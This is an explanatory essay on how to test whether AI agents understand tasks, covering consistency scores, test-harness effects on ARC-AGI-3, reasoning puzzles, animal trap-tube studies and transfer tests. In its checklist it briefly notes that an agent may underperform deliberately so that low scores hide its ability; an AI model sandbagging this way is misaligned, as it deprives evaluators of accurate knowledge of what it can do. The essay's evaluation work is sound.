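The four prompts in a family are supposed to need the same ability. A model that can't count overlapping objects should do badly on all four counting prompts, while the failures of a model that can count them but sometimes slips should be scattered. So the researchers checked whether failing one prompt predicted failing the others in its family.

It did, but only weakly. Among the 12 best models, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would have been if the prompts were independent. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, depending on the model, it failed on just one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. This pattern is hard to explain by a missing ability that the whole family needs. For the two weakest models in the table, the gap was about 11 or 12 points, so missing abilities may explain more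 of their failures.

But different models tended to fail the same prompt, so many of the failures weren't random slips either. In families where at least three of the 18 models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three prompts together produced 11 failures.

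Something about that prompt must be causing the models to fail. Perhaps they share a rule that is nearly right but doesn't cover this case, as Paul did when he kept left but looked the wrong way at the junction. Perhaps they have a sound rule, but some detail of the prompt regularly triggers a cruder habit, as tiredness did with Anne. Or the prompt may be harder than related ones, or its answer key may be wrong. Changing one detail of the prompt at a time might distinguish these explanations, but repeating it unchanged won't.

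A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of cases. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In 8%, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question and ignored the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise, which looks like imitation. In 132 cases, a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of these cases, the model could do the task, because it worked out the correct result step by step, but it then wrote down a different answer.

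About 3% of the failed runs were refusals on safety grounds, and another 2% hit a length limit before reaching an answer. These failures have little to do with understanding, but one is enough to fail a family. If the researchers had counted them as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on family pass^4 instead of 63.0%. An evaluator testing for understanding should report them separately.

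### What the exam can't show

The scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made a model fail. They tried the first version of each prompt, called the seed, four times on each of five models and discarded it if no model made a mistake. They screened the variants in a similar way on seven models. None of those seven is among the 18 in the results, and 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished writing prompts, but newer models may well share weaknesses with older ones. The researchers also used answers from the 18 models when they later audited the prompts and cut each family from five prompts to four.

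The comparison with people has a different problem. For each seed, four people who had not worked on it made one attempt each, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept the seed's family if at least three of the four solved it. In the final test, all four people solved 86 of the 136 seeds, and three of the four solved the other 50.

The human result of 86 out of 136, or 63%, is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The 63% is how often four different people all solved a prompt with one attempt each, while the 92.4% is how often one model solved four related prompts four times each. Nobody gave a person the same prompt repeatedly or tested people on the variants. So for the spatial prompt that 15 models failed, there is a manual check that the question was clear, but no record of how people do on it.

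The researchers also dropped seeds that people found hard and seeds that models found easy. Dropping the seeds that people found hard raised human accuracy on a single attempt from 80.3% to 90.8%. The closest to a fair comparison is on single attempts at the final seeds, where the 18 models averaged about 90%, much the same as the people.

If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of success on each attempt, their chance of succeeding on all 16 would be 0.908¹⁶, or 21%. This estimate is almost certainly too low. The same calculation gives 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, well below its actual 92.4%, because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and a person's might be too. Still, we can't safely assume that people would pass nearly every family, since three of four people answered a question about an event that never happened with the name of a real treaty.

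The models were still inconsistent when Kelly and colleagues kept only the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, almost exactly as before. People were most accurate on the questions about images, where the models were least accurate.

### When the tools fail

An agent in use depends on other software, which sometimes breaks. In *Claw-Eval*, a test of agents on office work and other practical tasks, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such failures. On 161 tasks, each call an agent made to a simulated service had a set chance of getting an error or a response several seconds late. The researchers raised that chance from zero to 60% in steps and ran three models three times on every task at each level.

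Pass@3 changed little, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6, the steadiest of the three models, fell from about 81% to 77% on pass@3 and from 70.8% to 56.5% on pass^3. Other models lost an average of 3.1 points on pass@3 and 9.3 points on pass^3.

Some of this contrast comes from how the scores are calculated. If an agent's success rate on a task drops from 90% to 80%, pass@3 drops from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 drops from 73% to 51%. The grading may also contribute, because a run must score at least 0.75 to pass, and part of that score depends on whether the agent recovered from the errors it met. A run with good work but poor recovery can therefore fail.

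This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues, who also injected faults, found that most models coped well. They used a lower fault rate, 20%, and compared average accuracy with and without faults. A modest fall in average accuracy can hide a much larger fall in the chance of succeeding every time.

An evaluator asking whether an agent understands a task should therefore record what went wrong in the agent's environment during each run. An agent that fails only when a service has returned an error may still understand the task well, and the record lets the evaluator identify the condition on which its competence depends.

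A better agent can have a larger gap. Without injected faults, pass@3 rose from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, while pass^3 rose only from 70.8% to 75.2%. The newer model can do more of the tasks, but it does a larger share of those only sometimes.

### Users who can't see the weak spots

People often call AI "jagged" when it does very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) examines what this means for someone who can't tell which tasks are which. He starts with the example of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which are stiff and safe, and 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this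 the inspection paradox. A walker who will accept an average of no more than 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though the average span is below that limit.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at randomly scattered points. Between two known points, a and b, it estimates. The right answer wanders unpredictably along the line, so the expected squared error at a task x is

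(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it averages 2/λ. The average error a user encounters is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the average error in a gap of average length.

Gans sets the value of using the AI at 1 minus the squared error divided by q, and the value of not using it at 0. The parameter q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the AI as a whole, and should accept it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see them uses the AI only where the squared error is below q, and always gains something. When q equals 1/(3λ), the first user gains nothing on average, while the second gains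 about 0.34 per task, a third of the value of a perfect AI.

Adding more known points makes the AI better everywhere, but long gaps remain long relative to the average. If the bridge has twice as many supports, its spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. The argument is theoretical, with no data on real systems, and it assumes that new known points are added at random. A developer who found and filled the longest gaps first could do better.

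The model describes agents like the first of the two office agents, whose weak spots stay the same. Suppose a correctly filed invoice is worth $1 and a misfiled one costs $1. Someone who gives all the invoices to either agent breaks even. If they find out which half the first agent gets right and give it only those, they make 50 cents per invoice in the whole pile. Sorting doesn't help with the second agent, because it has a 50% chance of misfiling any invoice.

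An agent could help its user by saying when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was in its answer. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell which answers to check.

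## Checking whether the test conditions hide or supply the ability

Test conditions can hide an ability an agent has or supply one it lacks. In Block's terms, they are part of the state *s* in which the agent has to perform. An office agent that knows the $500 rule may still misfile invoices because the harness deletes its notes after every invoice or cuts off its answer before it names a folder. Another agent that doesn't know the rule may file every invoice correctly because its harness sorts the pile by amount first.

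### The checks in order

The first two checks need no new runs, so they are the cheapest.

1. Read the failed runs, and count refusals, cut-off answers and software errors separately from wrong answers. If they make up most of the failures, the score is not yet evidence about understanding.
2. Confirm that the task has a solution and that the instructions mention everything the grader requires. If a careful person with the same instructions can't tell what to do, repair the task or drop it.
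3. Raise the limits on reasoning and on the length of the answer. If the score rises, the agent had lacked room. If it doesn't, the cause lies elsewhere.
4. Let the agent keep what it has seen and worked out. If the score rises, it had been losing its progress.
5. Take away tools, hints and any step that the harness performs, one at a time. If the score falls, the success belonged to the agent and the help together.
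6. Run a much weaker model in the same harness. This is a control condition, a matched run that replaces the supposed source of success. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the agent's ability explains little of the score.
7. Before comparing the agent with people, give both the same instructions, practice and tools.

An agent may also underperform deliberately, in which case a low score reveals little about its ability even under good conditions.

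### Room to write the answer

A dispute that began in June 2025 concerned the second and third checks. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used four puzzles to study models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

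The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size they solved none. Near that size they began to reason less, although they had plenty of room to reason more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. The researchers suggested that it had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. They concluded that such models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

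Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. It made three objections:

- The models had to write out every move, and *n* discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so answers for the largest towers could not fit within the output limit.
- Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.
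- When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, the models wrote one.

Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The first objection doesn't explain all the failures. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the limit was about 64,000. If each move takes ten tokens, 15 discs need about 328,000 tokens, but ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at ten discs. The second objection is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, who can cross. The third is weak evidence of understanding, because the Tower of Hanoi is a stock programming exercise and the models may have memorised the solution.

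*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), tried to remove both faults. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the models still stumbled at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. So the test was to blame for much of the failure on River Crossing but not for most of the failure on the tower. (A puzzle with 100 pairs needs a bigger boat and may be easier than it sounds, since a short pattern of crossings can be repeated.)

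An agent that really does get a long list of moves wrong may still understand the procedure. Suppose it knows the procedure and makes each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish a five-disc puzzle (31 moves) in 73% of runs, eight discs (255 moves) in 8%, and ten discs (1,023 moves) about once in 29,000 runs. Its score collapses even though it understands the procedure equally well at every size. Such errors would explain why giving the models the procedure helped so little, but not why they reasoned less as the puzzles grew.

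*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) later reported an error-free run of the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The harness gave a small model the procedure, asked it for one move at a time, and sampled each move repeatedly until one answer was clearly ahead. The run therefore shows that the model can reliably apply a stated rule to one position, but it isn't evidence that the model could plan the solution itself.

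### Room to reason

Many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models on Humanity's First Exam at more than one setting. More effort mostly made the models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all 16 runs on four related prompts, rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its maximum. Even at low effort, both models had a more than 99% chance of succeeding in at least one of the 16 runs.

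Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a score above 99% can barely rise. Scores on single prompts make a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass@4 rose by 8 points, from 86.4% to 94.5%, while its pass^4 rose by 18, from 71.4% to 89.2%. So the extra reasoning mostly prevented lapses, but it also helped the model solve some prompts it had almost always failed.

Most of the benefit from reasoning came at low effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on family pass^4 with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. From low effort to the highest setting tested, GPT-6 Astra gained 2.5 points, Gemini 4 Neon lost one and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18.

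The effect of effort also depended on the kind of task. With more effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. An evaluator who tested only at low effort would have concluded that the model was worse at following rules than at reading images, but at higher effort it was better at following rules. The small gain on images makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because further reasoning then begins from an error, such as seeing five keys where there are six.

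More effort can also make a model reach its output limit before it answers. At maximum effort, this happened to Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 2.0% of runs, but those runs were spread across 14.7% of the families.

### What the agent can remember between steps

An agent that acts over many steps also needs to remember what it has worked out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by how few actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can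 keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
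| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with only its notes and maximum effort. In the 167 cases where it solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, so the model had probably been repeating a lot of its earlier thinking in the Standard harness.

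OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

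Much of the improvement may come from the way the adapter handles long conversations, and not only from the preserved reasoning. GPT-6 Astra improved just as sharply with its effort set to none, when it presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two changes, so an evaluator who wanted to know the cause would have to make them one at a time.

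In the Standard scores, more effort helped at every step except from "none" to "low", where the score fell from 35.2% to 17.5%. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. It may be chance, because ARC Prize publishes a single run for each setting rather than an average of several. Perhaps more games ended early in the low run, which cost less than the pattern of the other runs would suggest. ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect when a model doesn't produce an output for them (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). A third possibility is that a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which it keeps, while a model at low effort does that thinking in hidden reasoning, which it then loses. That would fit the adapter results, where low effort did slightly better than none. Repeating both runs would test the first explanation, and comparing their notes would test the third.

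### Which figure measures the model?

The adapter is a general-purpose feature with no information about the games, so it can't have supplied their rules. The score of 99.9% is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar rules and act on them. To get a high Standard score, the model must also recognise what is worth writing down and continue from its notes alone. A low Standard score is weak evidence that the model didn't understand a game, since it may have understood the game and then lost what it knew.

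The adapter score is more relevant for people who run the model in software that preserves its reasoning, as ChatGPT does, while the Standard score is more relevant for people who pass work from one session to the next through written notes.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Reporting both seems right, as long as people who quote the scores also say which harness was used.

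OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the model's 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but Astra missed more than a third of the available score.

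The harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter, but in the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's scores differed even more, at 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness.

### When the harness does part of the work

While an adapter gives the model back its own earlier work, other harnesses contribute work of their own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes the model identify the objects in the game, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official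 harness and 38.3% with its memory restored.

Schema didn't give the model the rules of each game, so the result is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can discover them when told how to investigate. It is poor evidence that the model would investigate that way unprompted. Some of the gain also came from rerunning every game on which the model scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and keeping the better score, which makes the result a little like pass@k.

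The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as the tester states the settings and the cost. He grants that using different settings for different companies' models may be unfair.

Harnesses built for particular tasks are hard to trust because their builders may have put their own understanding of the task into them. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with the same harness of this kind. We would expect this pattern if the builders had done so for the first game. Testing the harness on games its builders have never seen is therefore a useful addition to the control with a weaker model.

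The case is different when the agent builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. In a maze game, the model started with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize attributes the score from such runs to the model and its tools together, which is fair when comparing it with people who had no tools. But because the model wrote the programs, they are also a record of what it worked out about the game, and an evaluator can check them for missing or wrong rules.

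### The same conditions for people and machines

An older study of grammar shows how unequal conditions can reverse a comparison. In the sentence "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds bark", a reader has to match "feeds" with "boy" rather than the nearer "gates", and remember "dogs" until "bark". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled nested sentences like this better than language models, which did worse than chance on some of the hardest. But the people had received instructions and practised with feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no explanation of the task.

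In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less than the human participants had received. The models then did better than the participants and handled deeper nesting than the participants had faced. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human results suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

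The examples may have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing an ability they already had, and the practice may equally have taught the people. An evaluator who wants to know what either can do without practice has to withhold it from both.

Giving people and models exactly the same test conditions is hard. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for everyone, so that neither people nor models get extra information or strategies. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their recent thoughts. To match GPT-6 Astra's conditions in the Standard harness, a tester would have to let a person keep notes but erase their unwritten thoughts after each move. The adapter comes closer to normal human memory, although a model that can reread its earlier work may recall details a person would forget.

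## Transfer tests: changing the situation and changing the rule

Once the test conditions are fair, an evaluator can find out what an agent's success depends on. A transfer test keeps the rule but changes the situation, so that repeating earlier behaviour no longer works. For example, an office agent that watched a clerk send Acme's large invoices to Review might now get large invoices from Birch. A stricter test also changes the rule and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Animal psychologists worked out much of this logic in experiments with a plastic tube.

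### The trap tube

A trap tube is a horizontal tube with food inside and a pit in its floor. An animal has to get the food out, usually with a stick, without losing it in the pit. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes the task as difficult for many species and warns that simple habits, such as favouring one side, might guide an animal's choices. An animal that succeeds may know that food falls into holes, or it may have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food.

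Experimenters separate these explanations by changing the tube in two ways. They can build a tube that looks different but works the same way. An animal that knows why the pit matters should need little or no new practice. Or they can keep the tube's appearance and make the trap harmless, for example by turning the tube over so that the pit is on top. An animal that avoided the pit because food falls into it should then stop avoiding it.

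In the original experiments, by Visalberghi and Limongelli in 1994, one of four capuchin monkeys learned to avoid the trap. She went on avoiding it after the experimenters turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. This does not show that she was acting from habit without understanding, because Silva, Page and Silva found in 2005 that adult humans also kept avoiding an upside-down trap. Avoiding it has no disadvantage, so someone who understands the tube has no reason to stop.

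In a better design, avoiding everything that looks like a trap doesn't help. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a tube for dogs with a working trap on one side and a harmless one that looks the same on the other. The dog tilts the tube to roll the food out and has to choose the harmless side.

In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?* (2009), Taylor and colleagues gave six crows a series of two-trap tubes. Three learned the first tube, and all three then solved a table with traps, which looked quite different but worked the same way. But they failed on a tube that had a hole as well as a working trap. Great apes had done worse at transferring from the tube to the table. In *Tubes, tables and traps* (2008), Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares reported that apes could solve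 both, but found no evidence that solving one helped with the other.

These results don't establish that crows understand traps better than apes do. The two teams used different procedures, and according to *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, just letting an animal pull the food instead of pushing it can change the results a great deal. The sample of three crows is also very small.

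Learning a first task is weak evidence of transfer. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, eight macaws and caiques had to pull trays of food through gaps, paying attention to the size of the tray or the gap. Six learned their first version. When the experimenters switched them to a problem that worked the same way but looked new, only one bird's results suggested that it had transferred anything.

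### From replay to a changed rule

The same logic gives four tests for an AI agent, each harder to pass by imitation than the last. The table applies them to the office agent, which has watched a clerk send invoices over $500 to Review.

| Test | What the agent gets | What success rules out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The clerk's five invoices again | An inability to operate the software | Copying the clerk's actions |
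| New instance | New invoices, with amount no longer tied to supplier, due date or position | Copying, and the shortcuts that the new data break | A cue on this program's screen |
| New surroundings | New invoices in a different accounting program | Reliance on the old layout | A habit that happens to match the rule |
| Changed rule, same surroundings | The same invoices, after a video in which the clerk reviews those under $500 | Any single fixed habit | A different shortcut for each video |

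The replay is worth running even though passing it proves little, because an agent that fails it may be unable to work the software at all. In that case, its failures on the harder tests would not show whether it understands the rule.

For agents that keep notes from one task to the next, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends running the agent on the new task twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with that experience wiped, keeping everything else the same. The difference between the two scores shows how much the experience helped or hurt. Raw records of past attempts sometimes make an agent worse at a new task, while short general lessons drawn from the same attempts don't. An average over many tasks can hide this harm, so the evaluator should also count the tasks that the agent solved only without its experience.

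### Removing the lesson, or swapping it

An agent may pass a transfer test without having learned anything from the lesson. Two control conditions check for this.

In the no-rule control, the agent gets only the goal. Liu and colleagues ran this control on 37 of ICLWorld's computer tasks with three models, and six of the 111 runs succeeded. Three of those successes came from one task, which required merging conflicting records. A file in the workspace gave the time of each change, and all three models kept the newest values, which happened to be the rule. An evaluator who finds such a task can drop it or change its rule.

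In the swapped-demonstration control, the agent sees a lesson for a different task. If it still succeeds at the original task, it wasn't relying on the lesson. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this control on robots that learn from videos of people. They trained robot-control programs on 45 household and workplace tasks, then tested them in simulation on five of them, such as folding a towel and hanging a mug on a rack. For the control, they changed only the video. One program, ACT, succeeded in 81% of trials with the right video, 31% with a video of a similar task and 30% with a video of an unrelated one. Another, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 67%, 3% and 0%.

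So ACT could do nearly a third of the trials without a relevant video, presumably because the objects on the table revealed the task. Reporting only its 81% would have made all of its success seem to come from the video.

Diffusion Policy's 0% shows that it depended on the video, but not that it understood what the video showed. It could have been using the video as a label to pick one of 45 memorised routines. Its results on five tasks absent from training fit that explanation better. It succeeded in only 7% of simulated trials on those tasks, and no program in the study averaged more than 13% on them.

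Removing the rule shows how well an agent can perform from guesswork and prior habits alone. Swapping in the wrong demonstration shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on what it was shown. But the wrong demonstration may also mislead the agent, so the drop in performance can overstate how much the right one helped.

### What ICLWorld's figures rule out

ICLWorld, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Every task comes with three rules that share a goal and a starting situation but require different behaviour. In one task, the agent must open a safe cell on each of several Minesweeper boards. The rule may be to choose the cell with the smallest sum of neighbouring clues, the one with the most unopened neighbours, or the one nearest the top left corner.

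The four weaker models had mostly copied what they saw on video, succeeding in 44 of 52 replays but only 24 of 52 runs on new instances. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 26 replays and 23 of 26 runs on new instances. Copying can't explain those 23 successes, although a shortcut still might.

On replays, the weaker models did much better with the video (44 of 52) than with the rule in words (30 of 52), but on new instances they did slightly worse with the video (24 against 28). A video of the same situation the agent is about to face contains both the rule and a complete set of moves to copy, and the weaker models evidently made good use of the moves.

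The written rules also allow the evaluator to subtract any difference in difficulty between old and new data:

loss due to copying = (fall with video) − (fall with text)

Across all six models, the fall was 29.5 points with video and 1.3 with text, a difference of 28.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 48.7). The effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain because the comparison uses only 13 tasks. All 13 were easy, because the videos for harder tasks showed only the part of the work that involved the rule.

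To test new surroundings, the researchers rebuilt each application with a different layout, navigation and visual style. On 37 tasks taught by video, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 78.4% to 81.1% and GPT-6 Astra from 75.7% to 73.0%, for an average change of zero. That rules out heavy reliance on where things were on the screen. A small loss might still be hidden, because some of the rebuilt applications seem to have been easier to use. Kimi K3, one of the weaker models, rose from 16.2% to 35.1% in the rebuilt applications.

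GPT-6 Astra's weakest result came from the changed-rule test. It solved 28 of the 37 tasks (75.7%) under one version of the rules and 18 (48.6%) under each of the other two, but only 14 (37.8%) under all three. A fixed habit could not have solved those 14 tasks under every version, because it would work under at most one.

Most of the fall from 75.7% to 37.8% reflects GPT-6 Astra's lower pass rate on two of the versions rather than a failure to switch between rules. An agent can't pass all three versions more often than it passes its worst one, so GPT-6 Astra could have solved all three on at most 48.6% of the tasks. If its successes on the three versions had been independent, it would have solved all three on about 18% (0.486 × 0.486 × 0.757). Its actual figure is much closer to the maximum. It is more useful to ask why two of the versions were so much harder for it than the third.

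How often a model follows a rule seems to depend partly on how well the rule matches what the model would have done anyway. In the number puzzle 2048, models often followed rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles, which players usually try to do. They followed a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner far less often. When the task was to label programming problems by difficulty, they did better with rules based on the number of worked examples on the screen than with one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. An evaluator who tests only one rule per task may therefore be measuring the model's existing habits. The easiest version for GPT-6 Astra was the hardest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

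Inconsistent performance could also explain some of the loss. Each figure comes from one run per task and version, so an agent must succeed on three single attempts to solve all three versions of a task. An agent that understood every rule but applied it only 80% of the time would do so on about half the tasks (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Carrying a causal structure to a new room

The tests so far either keep the same rule throughout or state the new one. Some knowledge is more abstract. For example, someone who has learned that one circuit breaker controls several rooms may look for a breaker in an unfamiliar house without knowing where it is.

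*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer with a puzzle called OpenLock. A virtual room has seven levers and a door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find the three pairs that open it. In a common-cause room, the three solutions start with the same lever and end with different ones. In a common-effect room, they start with different levers and end with the same one. The other three levers do nothing. The levers' positions, colours and labels change from room to room, but the structure can stay the same.

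The researchers compared four language models with people, using human results that an earlier team published in 2018. The people had played earlier rooms, whereas the models read all three solutions to a previous room with the same structure.

| | Attempts for all three solutions, first room | With experience of a similar room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
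| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Among the models, only Gemini 3 Flash's overall improvement was statistically significant. Experience cut the number of attempts people needed to find their first solution from 9.0 to 5.0, but no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini 3 Flash improved on the second solution, which took 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved there. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people form causal schemas that guide them from the start, whereas models must first map the new room, and they call this difference qualitative.

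The evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim. A player who knows that three solutions share a lever still can't tell which of the seven relabelled levers it is. Once the player has found one solution, it knows which lever to keep and which to replace. An ideal learner would therefore see most of its reduction in attempts when looking for the second solution. Gemini 3 Flash showed this pattern, nearly always finding the second solution on its first try.

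People may also have started faster partly because they had practiced the game itself, which the models could not do by reading solutions. Xiang and colleagues gave the models only solutions with the matching structure, so it would help to also test solutions with the opposite structure. If those helped just as much, the benefit would come from familiarity with the puzzle. If they made the second solution slower to find, that would be good evidence that a model was applying the structure.

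The four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Even then, Gemini 3 Flash needed fewer attempts with no experience than people needed with experience. An agent that already solves new problems efficiently may have little to gain from transfer, so a small gain is weak evidence that it has failed to grasp what the problems share.

### A related world and a control world

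A good transfer test also checks that an agent stops using a lesson where it doesn't apply. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) includes this check in a test of scientific discovery. Agents investigate simulated systems with hidden equations, such as two populations competing for food. Each agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes a small program to predict how the system behaves. The researchers then score the program on experiments the agent never saw, including more extreme conditions and much longer runs.

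For the transfer test, they took one mechanism, such as a response that levels off as its cause grows, and built three worlds around it:

- The first world contains the mechanism.
- The related world contains it too, but acting on different variables within different equations.
- The control world is identical to the related one, except that another mechanism takes its place.

After an agent had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it tackled the related world and the control world. One copy started with the program the agent had written for the first world, one with the true program for that world, and one with no program. If a correct program helps in the related world but not in the control world, the help must come from the shared mechanism, not from having an example of a well-written program.

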